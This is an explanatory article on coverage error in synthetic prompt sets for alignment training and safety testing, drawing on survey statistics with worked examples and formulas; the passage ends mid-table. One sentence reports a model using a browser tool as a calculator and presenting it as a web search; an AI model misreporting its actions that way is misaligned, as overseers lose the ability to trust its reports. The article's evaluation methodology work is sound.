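# Coverage error in synthetic prompt sets used for alignment training

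## What is coverage error in a synthetic prompt set?

Coverage error in a synthetic prompt set is a mismatch between the situations in which a developer wants a language model to behave well and the situations that the developer's method of writing prompts can produce. A synthetic prompt set is a collection of user messages or task setups that a language model writes and that developers use to train or test a model. The idea comes from survey statistics, where coverage error is a mismatch between the people a pollster wants to know about and the list from which the pollster picks whom to call. If a developer's method never produces a message in Swahili, or a conversation that turns hostile after twenty polite exchanges, the safety training contains no example of how the model should respond there, and the model's behaviour in those cases depends on whatever it learned elsewhere.

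### How training uses prompts

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the right name, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further training, called post-training.

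Alignment training, the part of post-training that aims at safe and honest behaviour, uses both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each prompt with an example answer and adjust the model to make that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they prefer. It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

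Both start from a prompt. Reinforcement learning lets a model try answers that no person thought of writing, but only to the prompts the developer supplied.

People can write prompts and answers by hand, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that collecting enough of them is very difficult. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes how newer training methods increased the demand for preference data and how automated generation grew to meet it. Developers also have no conversation logs for a product that has not launched.

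Language models write many of the prompts used in alignment training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes WildJailbreak, a public dataset for safety training in which GPT-4 wrote harmful and harmless requests, each in a plain and an adversarial version. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its Claude models use the company's constitution, a long statement of the values Claude should have, to generate conversations, answers and rankings of answers for training. Both are examples of prompt expansion, in which a language model turns a small input, such as a list of topics or a written policy, into many prompts.

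Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of alignment training at Anthropic, that they cannot enumerate every scenario in which Claude might misbehave. They hypothesize that where safety training provides "insufficient coverage", the model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They use "coverage" informally, but survey statisticians have stricter terms for it.

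### From the telephone directory to the prompt generator

A pollster wants the opinions of a city's registered voters and calls numbers from the telephone directory. The registered voters are the target population, the directory is the frame from which the pollster draws, and the numbers called are the sample. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) defines undercoverage as people in the population who are missing from the frame, and overcoverage as entries in the frame from outside the population. Here, voters without a listed number are undercoverage, while shops and residents who cannot vote are overcoverage. Statisticians often also count duplicates as coverage error, such as a voter with two lines, who has two chances of getting a call.

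Suppose a developer is building an assistant for a pharmacy. The developer gives a language model a list of 200 medicines and asks for 50 customer questions in English about each, for a total of 10,000 prompts. The target population is every user situation in which the assistant should behave well, weighted by how much each one counts. A user situation includes the wording of the request, the conversation so far, the user, the language, the system prompt (the pharmacy's standing instructions to the model) and any tools the model can use, such as one that places orders.

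The frame is the set of situations that this method can produce with non-zero probability, and the 10,000 prompts are a sample from it. The method produces only opening questions in English, so undercoverage includes the customer who writes in Spanish and the one who mentions an overdose in the eighth message of a chat about something else. Overcoverage includes questions that no customer would ask and the same question about missed doses repeated for medicine after medicine.

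Coverage error is harder to see in a prompt generator than in a telephone poll. A pollster can compare the telephone directory with the electoral roll, but a prompt generator's frame exists only as a procedure, so nobody can read through it. Puts and colleagues borrow an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory owner whose machine makes bolts and packs them in boxes of 100 can ask how many bolts in one box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. Counting the bolts in the box answers the first question but not the second, which also covers bolts the machine has yet to make. Similarly, reading a finished prompt set shows what it contains, but not whether the generator could ever have written the missing Spanish message.

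A frame can also look complete at one level and have gaps at the next. The US Census Bureau's address file covers occupied homes well, according to *Chinks in the armor*, a discussion of threats to household surveys, but surveys persistently miss individual people inside the homes they reach. In the March 2013 round of the Current Population Survey, coverage was 85 percent for the whole population and as low as 61 percent for Black men and women aged 20 to 24. Similarly, the pharmacy's list may include every medicine but leave out whole kinds of customer under each one.

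Frames also go out of date. *SpecAlign* argues that BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two purpose-built safety datasets, are vulnerable to attacks that emerge later because they rely on fixed taxonomies.

### Coverage among the other errors

Survey researchers distinguish coverage error from several other errors that can spoil a result. They use the total survey error framework, which identifies what can go wrong at each step from a survey's design to its final estimate. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) explains the framework clearly while adapting it to data from online platforms. The framework divides errors into measurement errors, which affect what the survey records about each person, and representation errors, which affect who ends up in the result. Coverage, sampling and nonresponse errors are all representation errors. The table gives examples of the main errors from the telephone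 poll and the pharmacy's prompt set.

| Error | Telephone poll | Synthetic prompt set |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The directory lacks voters with unlisted numbers | The method yields only English, so customers who write in Spanish never appear |
| Sampling | By chance, the pollster dials too many retired people | By chance, one run contains very few questions from worried parents |
| Nonresponse | Some people refuse to take part | The generator sometimes refuses to write a question about lethal doses |
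| Measurement | A respondent hides a true preference | A grading model gives a high score to an answer that recommends a dangerous dose |
| Processing | A clerk enters an answer under the wrong code | A script shortens long conversations and deletes the message that mentions an overdose |

The framework also includes validity, which is whether the questions capture the intended concept, and adjustment error, which arises when statisticians reweight the results.

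Coverage error and nonresponse error call for different repairs, but even specialists have confused them. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* mailed about 10 million ballots, mostly to people in telephone directories and car registration lists. It got back some 24 percent and wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Textbooks have blamed the lists, because people with telephones and cars were richer and voted Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reanalysed a 1937 Gallup survey that had asked people whether they received a ballot and whether they returned it. Roosevelt won 62.5 percent of the two-party vote. His share was an estimated 56.6 percent among everyone on the magazine's list and 42.9 percent among those who returned the ballot. The lists therefore account for 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for 13.7. The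 Gallup survey was small and did not use random sampling, and Lusinchi does not consider the question settled, but on this evidence better lists alone would not have corrected the prediction.

With prompt generators, nonresponse needs to be distinguished carefully from undercoverage. If a model refuses to write about lethal doses one time in three, that is nonresponse, and asking again will fill the gap. If it refuses every time, or if a filter removes every such prompt, that is undercoverage, because the situation is no longer in the frame.

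Research on language models has so far studied measurement error more closely than coverage. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts the survey framework to model evaluation rather than training. On 141 safety items from the AILuminate benchmark, differences among three judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the results, the interaction between judge and item for another 16.7 percent, and prompt wording for less than 0.5 percent. The last figure reflects only rewordings of the same 141 situations, so it doesn't show that the choice of prompts matters little. The framework deals with reliability and leaves out coverage, which it classes as a question of validity that needs outside data.

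### Why more prompts do not help

Groves and colleagues write in a standard textbook, which Sen and colleagues quote, that coverage error "exists before the sample is drawn". The pollster's directory lacks the unlisted voters whether the pollster calls ten people or everyone in it. Sen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers studying a social media platform can sometimes collect every account on it. The researchers then have no sampling error, but they know nothing more about people who never joined.

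The same holds for the pharmacy. The developer introduces the coverage error by choosing the list of medicines, the instruction to write in English and the single-message format, before the generator writes any prompts. Increasing the run from ten thousand prompts to ten million would still produce no Spanish messages, so the developer can correct the error only by changing the method.

Unlike situations the generator cannot produce, rare ones are likely to appear in a large enough prompt set. If a generator produces a situation with probability p, the chance of it appearing at least once in n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million and n at 10,000, the chance is about 1 percent. With ten million prompts, the developer can expect about ten examples. If p is zero, the chance is zero for every n. A developer who sees no example in 10,000 prompts cannot tell whether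 the situation is rare or impossible for the generator. A language model can in principle produce almost any text, so zero probabilities come mostly from constraints around the model, such as a closed topic list, a fixed format, or a filter.

Some evidence that language models miss people in this way comes from a related use, simulating survey respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports on a measure by Kumagae and Kaneko of how far each human respondent's answers are from the nearest simulated set, relative to the distances between humans. On two US social surveys, all six language models they tested left human respondents uncovered, and every one had a larger gap than a fairly simple statistical model fitted to the human answers. The statistical model had an advantage, because a prompt generator usually has no human data to fit. The comparison also does not separate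 answers that the language models could never give from those they rarely give.

Held-out testing does not expose the gap either. Machine learning practitioners normally set aside part of their data and test the trained model on it. Puts and colleagues, who adapt the survey terms to machine learning as training population, training frame and training sample, point out that the test data then come from the same population as the training data. Such a test can establish that the model learned the relationships in that population, but not that it works beyond it. If the pharmacy's developer holds back 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, they too will all be opening questions in English, and the developer could not tell from even a perfect score how the model will respond to a customer who writes in Spanish.

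### What survey methods can say about training

In *Position*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue for applying survey methods to training data. They focus mainly on labelers, the people who mark a post as offensive or choose the better of two answers. They argue that labeling resembles filling in a web survey and that both require accurate responses from people who represent the relevant population. Labelers often don't represent that population. For example, of the workers who labeled data to fine-tune InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, 22 percent were Filipino and 22 percent were Bangladeshi.

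A survey about health insurance conducted in doctors' waiting rooms would overstate how many people are insured, because insured people are more likely to be there. The estimate is biased because a person's chance of being asked is correlated with their answer.

Applying this to prompts extends their argument, but the mechanism carries over easily. If the situations that language models readily think up are also the ones they readily handle, a synthetic test set will make the model under test look safer than it is. We need data to determine whether that correlation exists and how strong it is.

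Eckman and colleagues also identify a difference between the two fields that limits how far survey theory applies. A survey estimates a quantity, such as the share of adults without insurance. A trained model applies a pattern learned from examples to cases that nobody labeled. When a developer uses a synthetic prompt set to test a model, the reported failure rate is an estimate, so the theory of coverage bias applies to it directly. When the developer trains on the set, the theory can identify what is missing but cannot predict how the model will handle it. The pharmacy assistant may serve Spanish-speaking customers well because what it learned in English carries over, or it may fail them completely.

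Surveys typically correct for underrepresented groups by weighting. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this method to training data, again to study labelers. They simulated a population split evenly between people more and less inclined to see a tweet as offensive, then built a training set in which the less inclined group supplied two thirds of the labels. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the labelers, which gives 0.75 for the less inclined group and 1.5 for the more inclined group. Because the second weight is twice the first, they duplicated each label from the more inclined group. Models trained on the unbalanced labels predicted the rate at which people took offense less accurately, and the duplication corrected this. The models barely differed in classification accuracy,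 so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, the correction did not clearly help.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no prompts in the set. If Spanish makes up 10 percent of the pharmacy's target population and 2 percent of its prompts, the formula gives each Spanish prompt a weight of five. If none of the prompts are in Spanish, the formula divides by zero, and there are no Spanish prompts to weight.

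All of this assumes that someone has specified the shares in the target population. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they gloss over the word "population", which could mean the people who regularly use a model or everyone it affects, and they leave the question to later work. A developer who writes prompts can't postpone it, because no situation counts as missing until the target population is defined.

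## Which user situations should the prompts represent?

The coverage error of a prompt set depends on how the developer defines the target population. Suppose that one in 10,000 conversations with a general chat assistant includes a user disclosing thoughts of self-harm, usually several messages in, and that the developer's prompt generator writes only opening messages. The generator misses most of these disclosures if the target population is whole conversations, but almost nothing if it is opening messages, because few users disclose such thoughts in their first message.

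### Messages, conversations and tasks

How rare a disclosure looks depends on whether you count messages, conversations or users. Suppose that conversations average ten user messages, that each user has 20 conversations a week, and that every disclosure is a single message from a different user. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a disclosure, then so does one message in 100,000, and one weekly user in 500 makes one. On average, 50,000 random messages would include half a disclosure, 50,000 random conversations would include five, and 50,000 random weekly users would include 100 who made one that week.

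Real figures also differ between users and messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a sevenfold difference. The figures for suicide are 0.15 percent of users and 0.05 percent of messages, but they aren't directly comparable because the first counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the second also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

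Single messages are the easiest unit to generate and grade, but whole conversations are a better unit for self-harm. Signs of risk can be spread across messages, as OpenAI notes in a separate post on sensitive conversations. For example, a question about rehoming a dog is harmless on its own but worrying if the user has spent the past hour talking about having no future.

For an agent, a model that carries out a task with tools, even a whole conversation is too small a unit. An agent sorting a user's email may find a goodbye letter in the drafts folder, although the user only asked it to tidy the inbox. The unit has to include the files and whatever the tools return. This makes each case hard to build, because a single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

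### Whose conversations count, and how much

The obvious way to weight situations is by their share of traffic, with each conversation counting once. Someone who has 200 conversations a week counts 200 times as much as someone who has one. A developer who wants users to count equally can give each user the same total weight and divide it among their conversations. For example, if disclosures of thoughts of self-harm occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the people who make them have five conversations a week while the average user has 20, weighting users equally raises the disclosures' share to 1 in 2,500.

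Weighting by expected harm changes the share far more. Suppose a bad response to a disclosure does 1,000 times as much harm as a bad response elsewhere, and the model fails equally often in both cases. Disclosures then get about 9 percent of the total weight, or some 4,500 prompts in a set of 50,000. They get 1 percent if the ratio is 100, and half if it is 10,000. The ratio has to be a judgement, because it can't be measured from conversation logs. Weighting by traffic also involves this judgement, since it treats all bad responses as equally harmful.

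The definition of the population should also include dates. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, quote Nohr and Olsen's argument that representativeness is always historical because it belongs to a time and place. OpenAI's 2026 study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and OpenAI warns that past traffic may not match future use after a product change, a world event or a change of season.

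Developers also have to choose which products to include. The same study's chat data came only from the company's "Thinking" models and from users who allow it to use their data, and production logs have other limits as a sampling frame. If the developer of the chat assistant adds a coding tool with equal traffic and no disclosures, the disclosure's share of traffic across both products halves to 1 in 20,000. A proportional set of 50,000 prompts then has two or three disclosures instead of five, even though the chat assistant's users are at no less risk than before.

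### What "representative" can mean

Developers who have settled all this may still disagree about what it means for prompts to represent the population. In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued how writers used "representative". *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021) sets out six main uses from their work. A set of 50,000 prompts would contain very different numbers of self-harm disclosures depending on which of the six its developers chose.

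| Use of "representative" | What it requires | Disclosures in 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| General acclaim | The author vouches for the sample without evidence | Any number |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing in the selection favours some cases over others | About five, varying by chance |
| Miniature | Each type has the same share as in the population | Five |
| Typical or ideal case | The cases resemble the average one | None |
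| Coverage | Every type appears, in any proportion | At least one |
| Vague term, made precise later | The author goes on to specify the sampling method | Depends on the method |

A "typical" case can exclude people without anyone remarking on it. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, whose researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They left Muncie's growing Black population out of the results, yet readers took the book as a portrait of the country. A developer who asks a language model for messages from "a typical user" similarly risks excluding some users without noticing.

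Most disagreements about prompt sets are over whether a set should reproduce user situations in miniature or include every type. A miniature preserves frequencies, so it can support an estimate of how often the model fails. But as traits are added, their combinations soon outnumber the prompts. Ochsner repeats a calculation by Gilbert and colleagues, who cross-classified a population by eight ordinary traits, such as sex, family size and region, and got 57,600 combinations. A set of 50,000 prompts couldn't include even one of each. Both approaches therefore need a short list of traits that matter, and *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out that a sample can be representative on one trait and not on another.

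Kruskal and Mosteller use "coverage" to mean that a sample contains every type, which can be confused with coverage error. Their term describes the finished sample, while coverage error concerns what the frame can produce. A generator that produces disclosures at exactly the right rate has no undercoverage of them, but a set of 50,000 independent prompts from it still has a 0.7 percent chance of containing none.

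"Diverse" describes how much the prompts vary among themselves, without reference to any population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, propose measuring coverage with diversity scores. One is Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. A set split evenly among cooking, travel, coding, homework and sport scores 1.609, the maximum for five categories, even though it contains no disclosures. Replacing five of the prompts with disclosures raises the score only to 1.610. The other score is the volume spanned by the items when each is represented as a vector. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard acknowledge that this volume doesn't directly show how much of the original population a sample covers. They also cite work in which choosing images for greater volume did not reliably improve the balance of men and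 women.

In reinforcement learning theory, "coverage" has a different technical meaning: it is a condition on the responses in a dataset. Theorists typically require the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) to stay below some limit, where π is the probability that a good model gives response y to prompt x, and μ is the probability of that response in the process that produced the data. A dataset can include many disclosures and still fail this condition, for example if every recorded response gives a helpline number and none includes a question about what has happened.

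In software testing, coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. One test with an explicit disclosure may be enough to run the line that displays a helpline. If the programmers wrote nothing to handle indirect disclosures, coverage can still be 100 percent. Coverage maps of prompts have the same weakness because they also measure coverage against a list that somebody wrote.

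### Sampling rare cases at a higher rate

A proportional set of 50,000 prompts has about five self-harm disclosures. Five examples can't vary much in language, user age, directness and position in the conversation, so the model can learn little from them. They are also too few to test the model reliably. If it responds well to all five, its true failure rate on disclosures could still be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 1,000 disclosures and no failures, that upper limit falls to 0.3 percent.

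Survey statisticians use stratified sampling to deal with rare groups. They divide the population into groups called strata, sample some strata more heavily than others, and correct the proportions afterwards. Unequal sampling rates are as old as modern survey sampling. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes how Anders Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical bureau, surveyed one in 16 residents of the capital in the 1890s but a quarter or a third of the residents in the small towns he selected, because each of those towns represented many others like it.

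Kiaer still wanted the sample to be a miniature of the country. Chasalow and Levy explain that the statistician Jerzy Neyman broke with that aim in 1934 by applying the word "representative" to the method instead of the sample. A representative method could then produce a lopsided sample. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson completed the theory by showing that statisticians can make a useful estimate with any selection probabilities, as long as these are known and positive. They weighted each unit in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which de Waal and Scholtus (2023) call surprisingly simple in hindsight.

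Suppose the developer tests the assistant on 1,000 disclosures and 49,000 other conversations. Disclosures make up 2 percent of the test and 0.01 percent of traffic, so each one gets a weight of 0.005, and every other conversation gets about 1.02. If the model fails on 20 percent of the disclosures and 1 percent of the rest, the unweighted failure rate is 1.38 percent. The estimate for real traffic is

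0.0001 × 20% + 0.9999 × 1% ≈ 1.002%.

If the developer then fixed every failure on disclosures, this figure would fall only to 1.000 percent. A traffic-weighted average barely reflects how the model treats suicidal users, so the developer should also report the failure rate for disclosures.

Finding the rare group is the difficult part in practice. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* calls sampling such a group relatively straightforward when the frame identifies its members, and a major challenge when it doesn't. Conversation logs don't identify them. If a million conversations contained 100 disclosures, a detector that is right 99 percent of the time would find 99 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 conversations without one.

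A developer who asks a prompt generator for 1,000 disclosures still has this problem, because nobody knows how likely the generator is to produce each kind. Horvitz and Thompson's condition therefore doesn't hold within the group. If all 1,000 are explicit and in the opening message, the weight of 0.005 restores the right share of disclosures overall but leaves the mix among them wrong.

### When to match traffic

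The best argument for matching prompts to real traffic is that it shows how often things go wrong in ordinary use, including in ways nobody thought to test. In its 2026 study, OpenAI replayed earlier conversations with a new model and predicted how often that model would misbehave after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose rates changed substantially, the method predicted better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. It would also have exposed a behaviour the developers had not listed, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search.

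Results on difficult prompts can also be a poor guide to the size of an improvement. On OpenAI's hard test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, an updated GPT-5 cut the share of inadequate responses from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. The estimated reduction in real traffic was 65 percent. For self-harm, the reductions were similar, at 61 percent on the test conversations and an estimated 65 percent in real traffic.

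Matching prompts to real traffic works poorly for rare and severe failures. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At one message in 100,000, the self-harm disclosure is common enough to measure. But if the model responds badly to one disclosure in ten, the failure occurs once in a million messages, which is below that limit. OpenAI keeps targeted tests for such cases.

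All of this evidence concerns testing, where the aim is to estimate a rate. In training, what matters is what the model learns from each mix of prompts. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared two mixes in a much simpler setting, predicting people's incomes from census records. They trained one model on a sample that mirrored California's workers and another on an equally large sample that favoured people with unusual combinations of traits. The first model predicted Californians' incomes better, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83, but the second did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (the remaining states and Puerto Rico). This supports using a different mix from current traffic when a developer expects the users to change. However, the models were linear regressions, which have to fit everyone with one set of coefficients. A large language model can learn a separate response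 for a rare case, so training on more rare cases may do less harm to its performance on common ones.

The model can also learn the rare response too broadly. If a tenth of the training prompts are disclosures and the rest are clearly cheerful or practical, the model may start giving a helpline number whenever a user mentions sadness. The developer then also needs prompts from novelists writing a suicide scene, students asking about Sylvia Plath and people who are just having a bad week.

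## How much error can missing situations cause?

Suppose a developer's test prompts leave out 4 percent of the target population. The model fails in 0.1 percent of the situations that the prompts cover and 5 percent of those they leave out. The measured failure rate is 0.1 percent, but the true rate is almost three times as high.

### The size of the bias

Let W be the uncovered share of the population, C the failure rate in covered situations and U the failure rate in uncovered ones. The failure rate in the whole population, P, is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

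P = (1 − W)C + WU

Subtracting P from C gives the coverage bias, which is the error in the reported rate:

C − P = W(C − U)

*Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2023) gives the same formula for surveys that rely on volunteers and other convenience samples. In the example, P is 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.296%, and the bias is −0.196 percentage points. The uncovered 4 percent of situations produce about two thirds of all failures.

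The bias disappears if the model fails equally often in covered and missing situations, so a large gap can be harmless. The same gap can also distort some results more than others. Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, calculated how the results of a large US health survey would change if only internet users could answer. About 15 percent of adults had not used the internet in the previous month. Leaving them out would lower the estimated share of adults in fair or poor health by 3.5 points and the share who smoke by 0.7 points, and would raise the share who binge drink by 1.4 points. Pew Research Center (2015) made a similar comparison for 406 of its own survey items, and only nine changed by 5 points or more.

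Small errors matter more in safety tests than in opinion polls because the rates are so low. An error of 0.2 percentage points would hardly matter in a politician's approval rating, but it triples a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the model fails k times as often in uncovered situations as in covered ones, the true rate is 1 + W(k − 1) times the reported one. Here k is 50, so the true rate is 2.96 times the reported one. If a developer knows nothing about U, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, which puts the true rate anywhere from 0.096 to 4.096 percent.

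Synthetic prompts can also make a model look worse than it is. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. Every model did so more often on prompts written by a language model than on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The paper treats the Stack Overflow rates as lower bounds on what users will see, but this follows only if real requests resemble the synthetic ones.

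Overcoverage can hide undercoverage. Suppose that a fifth of the developer's test prompts are requests no user would make, and that the model fails on 1 percent of them. The measured failure rate is then 0.28 percent, which is close to the true rate of 0.296 percent because the two errors nearly cancel. If the developer then fixes every failure on the unrealistic prompts, the measured rate drops to 0.08 percent, but users are no better off.

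### How training changes the uncovered rate

Training can change U even though it included none of the uncovered situations, because some of what the model learns may carry over.

Let B be the model's failure rate before training, and assume for simplicity that it is the same everywhere. Let r be the carry-over, here the fraction of the improvement in covered situations that also reaches uncovered ones. Then U = B − r(B − C), and the coverage bias becomes

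C − P = −W(1 − r)(B − C)

With B at 5 percent, and with training that brings C down to 0.1 percent, the example works out as follows.

| Carry-over | Failure rate in uncovered situations | True overall rate | Rate the test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (r = 1) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Partial (r = 0.5) | 2.55% | 0.198% | 0.1% |
| None (r = 0) | 5% | 0.296% | 0.1% |
| Negative (training does harm) | 10% | 0.496% | 0.1% |

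The case in the last row can occur because a model can learn a response too broadly. For example, it might start giving users in Chile a US helpline number when it would previously have directed them to a local service.

Two quite different models can have an average carry-over of 0.5. One improves halfway in every uncovered situation, while the other improves fully in half of them and not at all in the rest, so that 2 percent of the population still has the original failure rate of 5 percent. The overall failure rate is 0.198 percent in both cases. The value of r has to come from experiments.

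### Testing with the same generator

The test's prompts, like the pharmacy's held-back prompts, come from the same generator as the training set, so the test measures only C and its result is 0.1 percent in every row.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) explains in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* why no analysis of the test results can get around this. Everyone in a sample has, by definition, been included, so the sample has no direct information on how inclusion relates to the outcome. If it did, statisticians could work out the error from the sample alone and subtract it.

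A shared frame also exaggerates progress, and the test becomes more misleading as training works better inside the frame. Suppose the developer trains on many more prompts from the same generator and cuts C from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, with no carry-over. The reported failure rate falls by 90 percent, but the true rate falls by only 29 percent, from 0.296 to about 0.21 percent. The true rate is then 21 times the reported rate, up from three times.

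In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained on health survey data can score well by memorizing a hospital's quirks if patients from that hospital appear in both the training and test data. They recommend keeping each such cluster entirely in one set or the other. A developer could do the same with all the prompts expanded from one seed. This would be a stricter test of whether the model has learned more than the seed's wording, but both sets would still lack any situations the generator cannot write.

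Finding what a list misses takes a second list made independently. In *Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing*, Eckman and Kreuter (2013) sent fieldworkers to list homes from scratch in areas that a US fertility survey had already listed. The new lists missed 13.6 percent of the homes on the old ones, or 8.7 percent of those that interviewers had confirmed. Because the survey had interviewed some of the missed households, Eckman and Kreuter could estimate how losing them would change the results. Assuming the old lists were complete, the new ones would have overstated the share of people who had used infertility services and the share in the lowest income brackets, each by about 12 percent. The estimated average number of sexual partners would have changed by less than 1 percent.

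They also cite their earlier finding that fieldworkers who receive an existing list to correct tend to leave its omissions in place. A second language model may likewise miss omissions when a developer shows it the first model's list of topics and asks what is missing, although the evidence comes from human fieldworkers in neighbourhoods.

### Why larger samples can mislead more

Running more test prompts from the same frame narrows the confidence interval around the wrong failure rate. If the developer runs 1,000 prompts from the frame and sees one failure, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.003 to 0.56 percent, which includes the true rate of 0.296 percent. With ten failures in 10,000 prompts, the interval is 0.05 to 0.18 percent, which excludes the true rate. With 1,000 failures in a million prompts, it is 0.094 to 0.106 percent.

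Meng derived an exact expression for the error of a sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and the value of the outcome, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. For a random sample of the roughly 140 million people who voted in the 2016 US election, ρ would typically be about 0.00008.

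Without random sampling, even a small correlation greatly reduces accuracy. Meng estimated the correlation, ρ, at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 survey. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

If the population in the prompt example is one year's conversations, and the developer tests every one that the frame covers, then f is 0.96 and ρ is about −0.18. By the identity, testing that 96 percent would be about as accurate as testing a random sample of 770 conversations from the whole population. A sample that small would contain only two or three failures, so it would estimate the failure rate poorly. A random sample of 10,000 would typically be off by 0.05 percentage points, about a quarter of the coverage bias.

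Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are a practical test of the identity because official records later showed how wrong each survey was. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Survey | Typical size | Who could take part | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
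|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with a phone or email contact on file | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | An online panel recruited by post, with tablets for people without internet | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found a similar result in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was less accurate than one with 2,700.

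Small surveys are not necessarily more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. In the US, too, coverage explains only part of the gap between the surveys. When Bradley and colleagues dropped the 21 people without internet access from one Axios-Ipsos wave, its overestimate grew by 0.5 points, far less than that gap.

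Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but argue that the data defect correlation does not identify the cause. In their hypothetical example, an intimidating interviewer gets everyone in a perfectly random sample to claim to be vaccinated. Calculating ρ from the total error would give a large value, although there was nothing wrong with the sampling. The real surveys also differed in their questions. Facebook users had to say whether they had had the vaccine, while the Axios-Ipsos question let people answer that they knew someone else who had, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation includes measurement errors of this kind.

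Their objection applies to prompt sets. If the measured rate is 0.1 percent on a synthetic test and 0.3 percent in real conversations, the developer can calculate ρ but still not know whether to change the generator or the grading model.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that ρ depends on how common the outcome is, so it can change even when the sampling does not. In the prompt example, if the model became ten times safer in both covered and uncovered situations, ρ would shrink from −0.18 to −0.06 with the same frame. So ρ is a poor way to compare coverage between a common failure and a rare one.

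Their last argument is that the Facebook survey was meant to track trends and compare places. On one date in March 2021, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. A synthetic test that gives the wrong failure rate may likewise rank two models correctly, provided its bias is similar for both. But suppose that model A fails in 0.1 percent of covered situations and 5 percent of uncovered ones, while model B fails in 0.2 percent and 1 percent. A does better on the test, but if 4 percent of situations are uncovered, B has the lower true failure rate, at 0.232 percent against 0.296 percent.

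### Weights and empty cells

Developers can weight prompts the same way they weight labelers, by dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification and the groups cells. For example, a developer might sort a million test prompts into cells by language and length.

| Cell | Share of population | Share of prompts | Weight | Failure rate |
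|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, English | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.05% |
| Long conversation, English | 26% | 8% | 3.25 | 0.15% |
| Single message, other language | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.27% |
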